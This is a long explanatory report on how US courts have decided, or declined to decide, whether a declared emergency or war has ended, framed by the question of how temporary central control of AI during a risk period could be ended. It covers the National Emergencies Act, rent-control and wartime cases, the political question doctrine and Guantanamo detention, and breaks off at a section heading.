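# Can courts decide that an emergency is over? Judicial review of continuing emergency conditions, and what it implies for AI

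## What does it mean for a court to rule that an emergency is over?

An emergency power is one that a government may use only while an exceptional danger exists. Legislatures usually write such powers into law in advance, because ordinary lawmaking can be too slow for a war or a run on the banks. In the United States, most of them are unavailable until the president formally declares an emergency. *National Emergency Powers* (2021), a report by Congress's research staff at the Congressional Research Service, lists four features of an emergency: it is sudden and of unknown length, it threatens life or well-being, somebody has to perceive it, and it calls for an immediate response. The first and third features cause trouble later, because nobody knows at the start how long the danger will last and the law does not always settle who judges whether it exists.

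So emergency powers can outlast the danger that prompted them. In 1972 the US Senate set up a committee to study how to end the one national emergency it knew to be in force, which President Truman had declared in 1950 over the war in Korea. *The National Emergencies Act of 1976* (Slater, 1977) recounts that the committee then learned of three more, declared in 1933 over bank failures, in 1970 over a postal strike and in 1971 over the balance of payments. About 470 provisions of federal law gave the executive extra authority during an emergency, such as allowing agencies to buy goods without advertising for bids. Several agencies had come to rely on such authority for part of their daily business, and when the committee proposed to end it, agencies argued for exemptions.

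Somin (2026) argues in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* that US presidents too often treat powers meant for unexpected crises as if they were unlimited. People subject to such a power may go to court and argue that the danger has passed. The official who holds the power will usually reply that the danger continues.

The question arises for AI because some people propose temporary central control of the technology. They expect an AI risk period, when advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and safeguards are not yet adequate, and they want some authority to hold unusual powers until it ends. Such control is temporary only if someone, such as a court, can find that the period is over and make that finding binding even when the controller disagrees.

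### Three different claims

People who object that "there is no emergency" may mean that it never existed, that it has ended, or that it continues but no longer justifies a particular measure. A court would have to find something different in each case. One example is the oldest US emergency still in force. President Carter declared it in November 1979, during the hostage crisis in Tehran, and blocked Iranian government property. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, yet every president since has renewed the declaration (Little, 2025).

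To rule that an emergency never existed, a court must find that the factual condition, the state of affairs the law requires before anyone may use the power, was absent on the day of the declaration. The relevant facts do not change during the case. If the claimant wins, the government never had the power, and everything it did under the declaration is open to challenge. Few people would have made this argument about the emergency declared over Iran in 1979.

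Before a court can rule that a real emergency has ended, it must decide whether the statute makes the power depend on the danger continuing, or only on the danger having existed when the president signed the declaration. The court then needs facts about the present as well as the past. It also needs at least a rough end date, because what the government lawfully did before the emergency ended normally remains valid.

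Whether an emergency is over also depends on how the danger is defined. If the danger in 1979 was the hostage-taking, the emergency ended in January 1981. But the renewal notices still refer to the whole "situation in Iran", and an emergency defined that broadly can last as long as the two governments are on bad terms. The latest notice, the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026), dated November 3, uses the broad definition and gives two reasons for renewal: relations have not returned to normal, and the agreements of January 1981 are still being implemented. Those agreements freed the hostages, so the settlement of the original crisis has become a ground for continuing the emergency.

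A claim that the danger has passed is also hard to assess because things may be calm as a result of the emergency measures. The government can argue that the threat would return as soon as it lifted them, and a court has no direct way to test that except by lifting them.

A challenger can avoid much of this by conceding that the emergency continues and attacking one measure. The court then compares that measure with the danger that remains, asking, for example, whether freezing a company's account still helps to counter the threat. If the challenger wins, the declaration and the other measures under it remain in force. That may not matter to the account holder, but it achieves little for someone who wants the government to give up the emergency power itself.

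### Four ways for an emergency to end

An emergency can expire, or the executive, the legislature or a court can end it. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026), a list kept by a law and policy institute, covers the 91 emergencies that US presidents had declared under the 1976 Act by June 24, 2026. It has examples of emergencies that expired, that a president ended and that Congress ended.

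An emergency can expire without anyone deciding that it is over. President Obama declared an emergency over the H1N1 influenza pandemic in October 2009, and no president appears to have renewed or terminated it, so it lapsed under the Act a year later. The legal effects of an emergency can continue after it expires, however, if another declaration covers the same ground. An emergency that protected Russian assets connected with the sale of weapons-grade uranium expired in June 2013, but the president had declared a new one with the same practical effect a year earlier.

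The executive can also end an emergency it declared. President Biden renewed the emergency over Zimbabwe in March 2023 and terminated it in March 2024. President Trump declared an emergency at the southern border in February 2019, Biden terminated it on January 20, 2021, and Trump reinstated it on January 20, 2025. Both of the later dates are inauguration days, which suggests that the change of president mattered more than any change at the border.

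The Brennan Center's list of emergency declarations includes one that Congress ended, for COVID-19 in April 2023, and none that a court ended. The list may understate what courts have done, because it tracks declarations, and a court can block an emergency measure while leaving the declaration in place. A court can even do this without considering the danger, if it finds that the statute never allowed the measure, as the Supreme Court did with the emergency tariffs in February 2026.

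### The National Emergencies Act and the veto

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 in response to the Senate committee's findings. The Act ended the powers based on the four old proclamations, effective September 1978, and set rules for new declarations. The rules for ending them are in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*.

Under these rules a declaration lasts for one year. To renew it, the president must publish a notice and send it to Congress within the ninety days before the anniversary. Nobody has to approve the notice, and the section on renewal does not require the president to show that the danger continues. Every six months each House of Congress must "meet to consider a vote" on whether the emergency should end. Congress can end it by passing a joint resolution under a fast-track procedure. A committee has fifteen days to report the resolution and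 the chamber then has three days to vote, unless the chamber decides otherwise. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) explains that the procedure is meant to let a simple majority reach a final vote.

Congress's six-monthly review has had little effect. *Trust the Process* (Manne and Weinberger, 2020) quotes a 2019 finding that Congress had never met to consider a vote on ending an emergency. In *Beacon Products Corp. v. Reagan* (1987), merchants who wanted to trade with Nicaragua argued before the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, that the emergency over Nicaragua had ended automatically because Congress had missed its review.

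Judge Stephen Breyer, who later joined the Supreme Court, rejected the merchants' argument for three reasons. First, the Act says that an emergency ends automatically if the president fails to renew it, but the nearby clause on congressional review has no such provision. Second, in 1974 Congress had removed from a draft a provision that would have ended emergencies after six months unless Congress extended them. Third, the merchants' reading would have had the odd result of ending popular emergencies, because Congress is least likely to hold a vote when few members want the emergency to end.

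Breyer also held that the president's renewal in 1986 in effect declared the emergency again. That defeated the merchants' other argument, about a flaw in the Act at the time of the first declaration. But it may help later challengers, who can argue that if a renewal is a new declaration, the facts on the date of renewal are the ones that count. The court in Boston did not need to decide that, and it did not ask whether Nicaragua was still a threat.

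The most important provision of the National Emergencies Act had a constitutional flaw. It originally allowed the two Houses to end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each and no signature from the president. President Ford called the provision unconstitutional even as he signed the Act. In 1983, the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case about a similar mechanism, that Congress can change people's legal rights and duties only by legislation, which must go to the president to sign or veto. Congress amended the Act in 1985 to require a joint resolution instead, which goes to the president.

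A president who wants to keep an emergency can therefore veto the resolution that would end it, and Congress needs two-thirds of each House to override the veto. If every member votes, 34 of the 100 senators can keep an emergency going against the wishes of everyone else in Congress. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, calls the two-thirds requirement "effectively insurmountable", and the record so far supports this. In 2019 majorities of both Houses voted to end the emergency at the southern border, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the override failed. Congress passed a second resolution that year, and Trump vetoed it in October. The 2023 resolution ending the COVID-19 emergency became law because Biden signed it.

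Emergencies have accumulated as a result. The Congressional Research Service counted 37 in force in November 2021. The Brennan Center's entries for June 2026 show 47 clearly in force and six more from 2024 and 2025 with no recorded renewal or end. *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*, an article in the newsletter The Preamble, has a similar total.

### Whether a court will answer, and how closely it will look

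A judge can consider whether a danger has passed only if the question is justiciable, meaning fit for a court to decide. In the United States, the main obstacle is the political question doctrine, which reserves some questions for the elected branches. Slater complained in 1977 that judges would not "look behind" a declaration to see whether an emergency really existed, and Diamond finds that courts still often treat direct challenges to declarations as political questions. The Congressional Research Service, however, describes disputes over the legality of emergency action as reviewable. Both accounts can be right, because a judge may decline to decide whether an emergency exists but still decide whether the statute permits the president's emergency actions.

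Whether a court can rule that an emergency is over depends largely on how the legislature wrote the statute. In 1976 a Senate committee deliberately left a definition of "national emergency" out of the Act so that each statute granting a power could set its own conditions. Some statutes do, such as the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the basis of most US sanctions, which requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least in substantial part from abroad. But nearly 100 other provisions, by Diamond's account, have no meaningful condition except the declaration itself. If a challenger to the use of one of those provisions argues that the danger has passed, the judge has little to measure the facts against.

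Once a court agrees to hear the case, it has to decide how much deference, or weight, to give the government's own judgement of the facts or the law. The argument for deference is stronger on the facts, because the government has intelligence reports and specialists that a court lacks, and has to deal with the consequences if a judge wrongly declares the danger over. The argument is weaker on the law, because deciding what a statute means is a judge's ordinary work.

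The standard of review is how closely the court checks the decision. Legal systems have their own names for the different levels, but for a claim that an emergency has ended the range is roughly this:

| How closely the court checks | What the court asks | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| No review | Nothing; it dismisses the case | The government wins |
| Good faith | Does the government honestly believe that the danger continues? | The government wins unless the challenger can show a pretext |
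| Reasonableness | Could a reasonable official conclude from this evidence that it continues? | The government usually wins, but must give reasons |
| Searching review | Does the evidence, once tested, support the government's reasons? | Either side may win |
| Fresh decision (*de novo* review) | Does the danger continue? | The side with the better evidence wins |

A challenger can lose under either deference or non-justiciability, but the government's obligations differ. If the question is not justiciable, the government need not explain itself. Even a lenient reasonableness test requires it to give the court some reasons and evidence, which the challenger can dispute.

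Diamond, who works at an environmental law centre, wants US courts to apply a stricter test, further down the table, when they suspect bad faith. His main example is the "National Energy Emergency" that Trump declared in January 2025 on the ground that the country produced too little energy. Trump renewed it a year later without further explanation, while his administration was obstructing wind power. Judges applying the usual lenient test seldom look beyond the documents the agency supplies. Diamond's proposed "harder look" would let them hold evidentiary hearings, order the government to disclose more of its papers, and ask whether the stated shortage was the real reason.

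The standard of review can decide a close case. When the evidence is mixed, a judge deciding the question afresh might find that the emergency has ended, but might also accept that a reasonable official could still see one.

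## Can a law stop applying because the emergency behind it has passed?

Some laws are constitutional only because of an emergency. A challenger can argue that such a law stopped operating when the emergency ended, even if its expiry date is years away. This doctrine, lapse through changed conditions, took shape after the First World War in US Supreme Court decisions about whisky and rent.

### Whisky after the armistice

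The fighting stopped on November 11, 1918. Ten days later President Wilson approved the War-Time Prohibition Act, which banned the sale of spirits for drinking from the end of June 1919. Congress said it aimed to conserve manpower and make war production more efficient. The ban was to last until the war had ended and the forces had demobilized, on a date the president would determine and proclaim.

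In October 1919 a Kentucky distiller and a New York firm of liquor dealers sued to get their whisky out of government-controlled warehouses. They argued, among other things, that the war emergency had ended since 1918 and the Act had ended with it. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hamilton v. Kentucky Distilleries & Warehouse Co.* (1919), Justice Louis Brandeis set out the evidence on both sides. Wilson had announced that the war was over, that the enemy could not resume it, and even that the army and navy had demobilized. Trade with Germany had resumed. But the Senate had just refused to ratify the peace treaty, the government still ran the railroads and regulated sugar prices, and American troops were in occupied enemy territory and in Siberia.

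The Court upheld the ban. Brandeis noted that in earlier cases, on prices fixed by states and on liquor in Indian territory, the Court had accepted or assumed that a valid law can lose its validity when circumstances change. He assumed for the sake of argument that the same was true of a war measure. But he required "a clear case", because Congress has wide discretion over war powers and the period it set for the ban had not ended. The liquor companies did not have a clear case, because there was no peace treaty and the railroads were still under national control.

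They also argued that the ban had expired under its own wording. They lost because Congress had required the president to proclaim that demobilization was complete, and Wilson had only mentioned demobilization in passing while vetoing another prohibition bill. Brandeis added that demobilization was not in fact complete, since the army was still discharging men, more than 12,000 of them in the first ten days of November. On the wording alone, however, the ban would have stayed in force until the president made the proclamation, even if demobilization had been complete.

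Learned Hand, the trial judge in New York, had already considered whether the president's opinion should settle the matter. Wilson wanted the ban to end, but Congress had overridden his veto of the bill to enforce it. Hand reasoned that letting the president's view prevail would allow him to excuse citizens from a law that only Congress could make. Hand was willing to assume that the ban might have been valid in July and invalid by November. He still upheld it, because he thought Congress could also deal with the disruption caused by millions of soldiers and war workers going home. This reasoning, which allowed the power to continue after the fighting ended, reappeared after the next war.

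### Rent control in Washington

The war had also brought a rush of people to Washington. In October 1919 Congress passed a two-year law that set up a commission to fix reasonable rents there and let tenants stay after their leases ended if they kept paying rent. A landlord named Hirsh wanted to remove his tenant, Block, and argued that the law took his property unconstitutionally. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him, five to four, in *Block v. Hirsh* (1921).

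Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the majority that a legislature's statement about public conditions deserves great respect but does not bind a court. He defended the rent law as temporary, reasoning that a time limit "to tide over a passing trouble" could justify a law that would be unacceptable as a permanent change. Justice Joseph McKenna, dissenting, doubted that the trouble was passing. Several states and foreign countries had adopted similar laws, and he asked whether they all faced conditions that no temporary remedy would cure.

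Congress then extended the law twice. In the second extension, on May 22, 1922, it declared that the emergency still existed and kept the law in force for two more years. That August the commission cut the rents at the Chastleton, an apartment house in the city, and backdated the cut to March. New owners, who had acquired the building after a foreclosure in September, sued in October. They argued that the emergency of 1919 had ended by 1922, so applying the law to them violated the Fifth Amendment, which protects property against the federal government. The lower courts dismissed the case without a trial because the Supreme Court had upheld the law in *Block*.

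The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924), and Holmes again wrote the opinion. He began with Congress's declaration of May 1922. He wrote that courts owed respect to its account of conditions at the time, unless it was obviously mistaken, but that its account of the next two years was only a prediction, which events could prove wrong. He then stated the rule that a law that depends on an emergency "may cease to operate if the emergency ceases or the facts change", even if it was valid when passed. The Court relied on this passage in *Baker v. Carr* (1962), its leading decision on political questions.

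So a law of this kind applies only while the danger continues. The renewal did not change that, because Congress's declaration about current conditions could not guarantee that they would last.

Holmes next considered what the Court could know without hearing witnesses. Judges may take judicial notice of facts too well known to need proof. It was public knowledge that the government had cut its demand for employees, which had been a major cause of the wartime rush to the city, and that other causes had weakened. The owners had also filed a sworn statement that new building had made it easier to find a home. The cost of living was still high, but Holmes held that this alone could not justify the law. If the only question were whether the law was in force on the day of the decision, he wrote, the Court would have to say that it was not.

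But the commission had made its order in August 1922, twenty months earlier. Holmes could not tell from what everyone knew about Washington in 1924 how hard it had been to find an apartment in 1922, and the date mattered because tenants were demanding refunds of rent they had paid since March 1922. He therefore sent the case back to the trial court to gather evidence on conditions at different dates and to preserve it in case of another appeal.

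Brandeis thought the Court should not have discussed the emergency at all. In his separate opinion, he noted that the commission had never notified the holder of the mortgage through which the new owners acquired the building, so the order could not bind them whether or not the rent law was valid. The fullest statement of the doctrine was therefore, in his view, unnecessary to decide the case.

Congress did not accept that the emergency was over. The Congressional Record (1924) for April 28, a week after the decision, contains a proposed text declaring that it "still exists", and on May 17 Congress extended the law for another year. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, disagreed in *Peck v. Fink* (1924). It had to decide whether the emergency still existed on May 2, when the commission had reduced another tenant's rent. The judges treated Holmes's remark about the present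 as a ruling that the emergency had ended by April 21, so they sided with the landlord. They added that the latest extension had no constitutional basis, warning that Congress could otherwise extend a temporary law forever. In *District of Columbia v. McKee* (1928), the same court applied that conclusion to the extension itself. It upheld the dismissal of a charge against a hotel manager who had failed to post his room prices in October 1924, because the duty to post them was part of the extended law.

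In these decisions, judges held that an emergency was over although the legislature had just declared that it was not. Challengers usually fail to win such rulings. But these were weakly supported, because Holmes had not needed to decide whether the law was still in force in 1924, and the appeals court cited no evidence of its own about housing. The court also did not explain why it denied Congress's declaration of May 1924, which described current conditions, the respect that Holmes had said such declarations deserve.

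### How later decisions narrowed the doctrine

The next important test came during the Depression, when a Minnesota law of April 1933 allowed courts to give borrowers more time to buy back property after foreclosure. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Home Building & Loan Assn. v. Blaisdell* (1934), a lender argued that the law violated the constitutional ban on state laws that impair contracts. The lender had bought the borrowers' property at a foreclosure sale for the $3,700 they owed, although it was worth about $6,000. A state court extended the borrowers' deadline to buy it back from May 1933 to May 1935, on condition that they pay $40 a month, the property's reasonable rental value.

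The lender lost, again by five votes to four. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that "Emergency does not create power", though it may provide the occasion for using an existing power. He cited *Chastleton* for the point that courts may always ask whether the emergency continues. But the Court now treated the emergency as one consideration among several, along with whether the law served a legitimate public purpose and whether its terms were fair to the lender.

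This made the doctrine less useful to challengers. A landlord who proves that a housing shortage has ended gains nothing if the legislature could have controlled rents without a shortage. From the late 1930s, US courts allowed much more economic regulation in ordinary times, so fewer laws needed an emergency to be valid. The doctrine still matters where a government relies on a power it would not otherwise have, such as the federal war power.

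The U.S. Supreme Court considered this question in *Woods v. Cloyd W. Miller Co.* (1948). President Truman had proclaimed the end of hostilities on December 31, 1946. Congress nevertheless passed a new rent control law, which took effect on July 1, 1947. The next day, a landlord in Cleveland demanded rent increases of 40 and 60 percent. The trial court sided with the landlord, holding that the proclamation had brought "peace-in-fact" and ended Congress's wartime authority over rents.

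The Supreme Court disagreed. Justice William O. Douglas, following *Hamilton*, held that the war power includes the power to repair the damage done by war. Congress had evidence of such damage. Builders had completed 715,000 homes in 1941 but only 169,000 in 1944, when construction materials were going to military projects, and almost 12 million veterans had come home in 1945 and 1946. Douglas acknowledged that a modern war can affect the economy for years, and that a power to treat every such effect could remove the limits on Congress. He answered that the use of the war power remained "open to judicial inquiry". But he cited *Chastleton* for the respect that courts owe to Congress's judgement, not for the rule that a law can lapse.

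The two decisions conflict less than they appear to, because Holmes had refused to accept high living costs in place of a housing shortage, whereas Douglas had figures for a shortage that the war had made worse. The larger change was that *Woods* required only that an effect of the war remain, and such effects can last much longer than the war.

Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result but was uneasy about this reasoning. He called the war power the most dangerous one to free government, because governments invoke it in haste and judges interpret it under the same pressures as everyone else. If war powers lasted as long as the effects of war, he wrote, they would be "as permanent as the war debts". He also would not let the government prolong them by maintaining a state of war only on paper. He voted to uphold the law because the United States still had armies abroad and had not made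 peace with its main enemies. He offered no test for when a state of war has become merely technical.

### A housing emergency with a number

New York's Emergency Tenant Protection Act of 1974 sets a much clearer condition. A local legislature can introduce rent stabilization only by declaring a housing emergency, and the vacancy rate for the housing concerned must be "not in excess of five percent" (quoted in New York Appellate Digest, 2025). The vacancy rate is the share of homes that are empty and available, so a low rate means that tenants have few alternatives.

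In 2022 Kingston, a small city in the Hudson Valley, counted vacancies in the buildings the Act covers, mainly those built before 1974 with at least six apartments. According to City & State New York (2025), the city found a vacancy rate low enough to declare an emergency. That November, a new rent board voted to cut stabilized rents by 15 percent. The Hudson Valley Property Owners Association and several landlords sued.

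The landlords challenged the vacancy survey. The result of such a survey can depend on choices such as whether to count an apartment under renovation as vacant and how to treat owners who do not reply. A trial judge upheld the emergency declaration in 2023 but ruled against the rent board. In Mid-Hudson News' *Court upholds City of Kingston's emergency housing declaration* (2023), the association's director welcomed the ruling against the board but complained that the judge had disregarded the facts about a "flawed vacancy survey".

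On June 18, 2025, the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, upheld the declaration and the 15 percent cut in *Matter of Hudson Val. Prop. Owners Assn. Inc. v. City of Kingston* (2025). The ruling was unanimous, according to LSHV's *In the News* (2025), a notice from a legal-aid group. The court rejected the attack on the survey because the landlords had not adequately shown that its method was unreliable. Casemine's *The "Reasonably Reliable and Relevant" Standard for Vacancy Surveys*, a legal commentary, takes its title from the test it draws from the case. The judges reviewed the survey for reasonableness. They examined how the city had reached its number, but they did not require a perfect count or carry out their own.

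The landlords had argued that no emergency existed in 2022, not that one had ended. Whether it had ended became a question soon after the city won the case. In August, less than two months after the ruling, The Real Deal's *Kingston rent stabilization in danger again* (2025) reported that a new city study had put the vacancy rate at 7.04 percent, above the limit for keeping the rent caps.

A judge asked to end Kingston's emergency on those figures would only have to check that the new count is sound and compare it with 5 percent. The state legislature had already decided how scarce housing must be to qualify as an emergency. The threshold may be crude, since a city at 4.9 percent is hardly different from one at 5.1, and it gives whoever conducts the survey some influence over the answer. Still, the dispute would be about a count that either side can check. The case this report later makes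 for similar conditions in AI law depends on finding something comparable to count.

*Chastleton* had no such number, but the facts were local and public. The justices worked in the city whose housing was at issue, and its landlords and tenants could both produce evidence about rents, building and vacant apartments. In *Hamilton* much of the evidence was also public, but it conflicted, and Congress had not specified how much demobilization was enough. *Woods* shows that statistics alone do not solve this problem. Builders completed 799,000 homes in the first eleven months of 1947, more than in any full year since at least 1937. But nobody had fixed how many homes would end the shortage, so the landlord could not use the figure to prove that the shortage was over.

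## Why do courts often refuse to say that a war or emergency has ended?

Holmes was willing to say that Washington's housing emergency had passed, but US judges have seldom said the same of a war or a declared national emergency. Some have held that the law lets only the president or Congress judge the danger, and others that a court has no reliable way to measure it. The first reason is older and comes from a dispute over a militiaman's unpaid fine.

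### From the militia to the enemy alien

In 1814, during the war with Britain, Jacob Mott refused to report when the governor of New York called out the militia at President Madison's request. A court martial fined him $96, and when he did not pay, a deputy marshal named Martin seized his goods. Mott sued to get them back. A law of 1795 let the president call out the militia in case of invasion or imminent danger of invasion. One of Mott's objections was that Martin had not shown that any such danger existed.

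The Supreme Court ruled against Mott in *Martin v. Mott* (1827). Justice Joseph Story held that the president alone decides whether the danger exists, and that this decision binds everyone else. He reasoned that a militia would be useless if each soldier could wait for proof before obeying, and that the proof might consist of state secrets. Story thought elections and a watchful Congress were the remedy if a president abused the power.

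*Martin* was about the start of an emergency, when there may be no time to argue. The Court took a similar view of the end of one in *Commercial Trust Co. v. Miller* (1923). A New Jersey trust company had refused to hand over securities to the Alien Property Custodian, the official who took charge of enemy property in the First World War. It argued that the war was over and the power to seize property had ended with it. Justice McKenna answered that a court cannot estimate the effects of a great war and name the moment when they stop. He wrote that the power to declare the necessity over lies with whoever declared it, and he placed that power in Congress.

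McKenna could have decided the case on narrower grounds. When Congress declared the war with Germany over in July 1921, it expressly kept the seized property in American hands until Germany provided for American claims, so it had already decided what should happen to such property in peacetime. But later governments could quote the broad statement, and it is hard to reconcile with *Chastleton*, which the Court decided only a year later.

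The leading case on the end of a war is *Ludecke v. Watkins* (1948). The Alien Enemies Act of 1798 allows the president to detain and deport citizens of a hostile country during a declared war. Kurt Ludecke was an early Nazi who fell out with Hitler and escaped from a concentration camp. Federal agents arrested him in December 1941. In January 1946, eight months after Germany surrendered, the attorney general ordered his removal as a dangerous enemy alien. When the Supreme Court ruled in June 1948, Germany had no army or national government.

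Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for the majority, held that the war was legally still on. He reasoned that a war ends by treaty, legislation or presidential proclamation, all of which are political acts. Truman's proclamation of December 1946 had declared hostilities over but stated that a state of war still existed. Frankfurter wrote that judges had "neither technical competence nor official responsibility" for deciding whether Germans like Ludecke remained dangerous after the fighting. Courts could still decide what the Act meant, whether it was constitutional, and whether a detainee was an enemy alien.

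Frankfurter did leave open the possibility that a court would some day have to decide whether a war that the government kept alive only as a formality had in fact ended. He called that question "too fraught with gravity" even to formulate until a case required it.

Four justices thought Ludecke's case did require it. Ballotpedia's *Ludecke v. Watkins, District Director of Immigration (1948)* lists them as Hugo Black, William Douglas, Frank Murphy and Wiley Rutledge. Black wrote that the idea of a continuing war with Germany, in the sense the Act intended, was "a pure fiction". Congress had passed the Act to stop residents from helping an enemy during a war, and in 1948 no German enemy was left to help. He added that between the armistice of the First World War and the formal peace, Congress had insisted on a fair hearing before the government deported enemy aliens.

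Douglas made a narrower objection, that Ludecke was entitled to a hearing on whether he was dangerous. A country under attack may have to detain people before hearing their cases, but Douglas saw no such urgency three years after the surrender. He had written the opinion in *Woods* four months earlier, so he was evidently more willing to let a finished war justify rent control than deportation without a hearing. According to MTSU's First Amendment encyclopedia, some of the dissenters also feared for free speech.

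Black had the stronger argument about the facts, which the majority hardly disputed. Frankfurter's rule has the advantage that a judge can easily check whether anyone has signed a treaty or issued a proclamation. But it also lets the government that holds the power control the document that would end that power. The United States did not formally end its war with Germany until October 1951.

### What makes a question political

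The Court tried to put its reasons in order in *Baker v. Carr* (1962), a case about Tennessee's voting districts, which the state had not redrawn since 1901. Justice William Brennan reviewed the cases in which the Court had declined to answer and drew six tests from them. Glass (2025), in *Partisan Emergencies*, an article in the Virginia Law Review, summarizes them. A question may be political if any one of these is true:

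- The Constitution clearly gives the issue to Congress or the president.
- There are no "judicially discoverable and manageable standards" for deciding it.
- A court could not decide it without first making a policy choice of a kind unsuited to judges.
- A court could not decide it without showing disrespect to another branch.
- There is an unusual need to stand by a political decision already made.
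- Different branches might embarrass the country by giving different answers.

Brennan then discussed the duration of hostilities. He quoted McKenna's broad statement from *Commercial Trust* but did not treat it as settling the question. He wrote that the Court had identifiable reasons for refusing to say when wars were over, mainly the need for finality. Citing *Martin*, he explained that an emergency calls for prompt obedience, which people will not give if the decision might be reversed. But deference "rests on reason, not habit", so courts should not defer where those reasons are absent.

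Brennan gave two situations in which these reasons might not apply. Finality may matter less when the measure is important but not central to the emergency effort, such as rent control. There may also be clearly definable criteria for deciding whether the emergency continues. "In such case", he wrote, the barrier to review "falls away", and he quoted *Chastleton* on a court's power to ask whether the emergency still exists.

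The passage does not make clear whether a challenger needs both conditions or only one. If clear criteria are enough, a court could review even a central war measure, provided Congress had specified when it should end. If a challenger needs both, courts cannot review the most important emergency powers, however precise the statute is. Brennan did not need to settle this in a case about voting districts, and the whole passage is commentary that does not bind later courts.

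Brennan also explained that courts sometimes defer because they need definite dates, a reason unrelated to respect for the president. In *The Protector*, a case from the 1870s, the Court had to date the beginning and end of the Civil War to decide whether an appeal was too late. The war had begun and ended at different times in different states, so the Court took its dates from presidential proclamations, which gave every litigant in a given state the same answer.

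Half a century after *Baker*, the Supreme Court narrowed the political question doctrine in *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012). Congress had passed a law allowing Americans born in Jerusalem to have their passports list "Israel" as their birthplace, but the State Department refused to apply it because US policy took no position on who owned the city. When the parents of one such child sued, lower courts dismissed the case as a political question. The Supreme Court sent it back. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the courts had to decide only whether the statute was constitutional, which is ordinary judicial work, and not the status of Jerusalem. He described the doctrine as a narrow exception and relied on only the first two of Brennan's tests. Three years later the Court ruled for the president on the merits, so the family did not get the passport entry.

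*Zivotofsky* is more useful to a challenger who can present the end of an emergency as a question of statutory interpretation than to one who needs a judge to assess the danger. That distinction was decisive in *Center for Biological Diversity v. Trump* (2020), in which environmental groups and others argued in a federal trial court in Washington that there had been no emergency at the southern border in 2019. Glass reports that the judge called this "a quintessential political question". The challengers argued that courts could interpret "emergency" as they do other statutory words, such as "genocide". The judge replied that genocide has a legal definition, while Congress had given no guidance on how dire a situation must be to count as an emergency.

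The Supreme Court itself rarely dismisses a case as a political question. It had done so only three times since the 1930s, according to a 2020 count that Glass cites. Lower courts use the doctrine more often, especially in Washington, D.C., where many challenges to federal action begin.

### The emergency that outlived the Korean War

For a quarter of a century after Truman declared an emergency in December 1950, litigants could argue that it had ended, but hardly any succeeded. Slater found only one outright win, in a federal court in California in 1962. The judge dismissed a charge of breaking gold regulations that rested on the 1950 emergency, remarking that a president who could create crimes by fiat would make the American system not much different from communism. The federal appeals court for the western states rejected that reasoning in *Pike v. United States* (1965).

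In *Sardino v. Federal Reserve Bank of New York* (1966), a Cuban sought the proceeds of his son's life insurance policy, which the Treasury had blocked. Judge Henry Friendly said that courts would not review a decision so much within the president's province, but he then reviewed it in one sentence. Although the emergency declaration was about Korea, he cited the thousands of American troops in action in Vietnam and said there could hardly be any doubt that an emergency existed.

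Another court dealt with that difficulty when the State Department refused to approve a passport for travel to Cuba. The judge pointed out that Truman's 1950 declaration of emergency cited the threat of "world conquest by communist imperialism" as well as the fighting in Korea. The judge thought a narrower reading would force presidents to issue a new declaration for each crisis. But a danger defined so broadly has no obvious end, as with the Iran emergency discussed earlier. The declaration could also justify measures that had little to do with Korea. In 1954 the Navy cancelled a private operator's lease of an Illinois airfield because the Army wanted the site for missiles. The lease allowed cancellation in a national emergency, and the Supreme Court agreed that the 1950 declaration was enough.

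A Treasury official told Congress that the government needed only a legal emergency "on the books", not actual or imminent hostilities, because the courts would not question it. Justice Douglas raised the problem of fair warning in 1972, when the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal from someone convicted under a law against destroying war property in wartime or a national emergency. He doubted that many lawyers, let alone ordinary people, knew that the emergency declared in 1950 was still in force. If they did not, they had no fair warning that the law applied to them.

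Slater suggested that judges could instead have let the executive rely on a declaration only for a reasonable time after the conditions behind it had passed. That would have required some judgement about world affairs, but less than deciding exactly when an emergency ended.

Under the doctrine that emerged, courts usually don't decide whether an emergency should be declared or continued, but they can review how the president uses emergency powers. In *United States v. Yoshida International* (1975), a dispute over import duties, a specialist customs appeals court referred to "the essentially political questions surrounding the declaration or continuance of a national emergency" and said that courts had not normally reviewed them. The appeals court for the western states repeated the remark in *United States v. Spawr Optical Research* (1982), but added that it could review whether the president's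 actions stayed within the power Congress had granted.

### Guantanamo and the end of hostilities

The prisoners at Guantanamo Bay had a better legal basis for challenging their continued detention. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), the Supreme Court read Congress's authorization of force after the attacks of September 11, 2001 as allowing the military to hold enemy fighters, but only while active hostilities lasted. Unlike the legal "state of war" in *Ludecke*, active hostilities are a factual condition, so detainees could argue, without waiting for a treaty, that they had ended.

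Mukhtar al-Warafi, a Yemeni, challenged his detention after President Obama announced that the American combat mission in Afghanistan was over. In *Al-Warafi v. Obama* (2015), Judge Royce Lamberth of the federal trial court in Washington would not decide the case on speeches alone, because politicians do not always say exactly what they mean. He looked at evidence of what US forces were doing, found that they were still fighting, and upheld the detention on that basis. The same approach would let a judge reject a president's claim that a finished war was continuing.

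The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court above Lamberth's, has been more cautious. In *Al-Bihani v. Obama* (2010), it called the end of hostilities a political decision and said it would defer to the executive, at least until Congress declared the war over. In *Al-Alwi v. Trump* (2018), Moath al-Alwi, whom the United States had held since 2002, argued that the conflict had gone on so long, and changed so much, that the authority to detain him had expired. The court answered that the authority lasts as long as the fighting does. It accepted the government's statement that fighting continued and noted that the evidence supported it.

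When the Supreme Court declined to hear al-Alwi's appeal in 2019, Justice Breyer wrote that it was past time to consider whether the law allowed what could amount to a life sentence. No court ever ruled that al-Alwi's war had ended. The government sent him to Oman in January 2025.

These cases are weak evidence of what a court would do if the facts favoured the prisoner. American forces were fighting in Afghanistan in 2015 and 2018, so a judge deciding the question independently would probably have reached the same result.

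### The Alien Enemies Act since 2025

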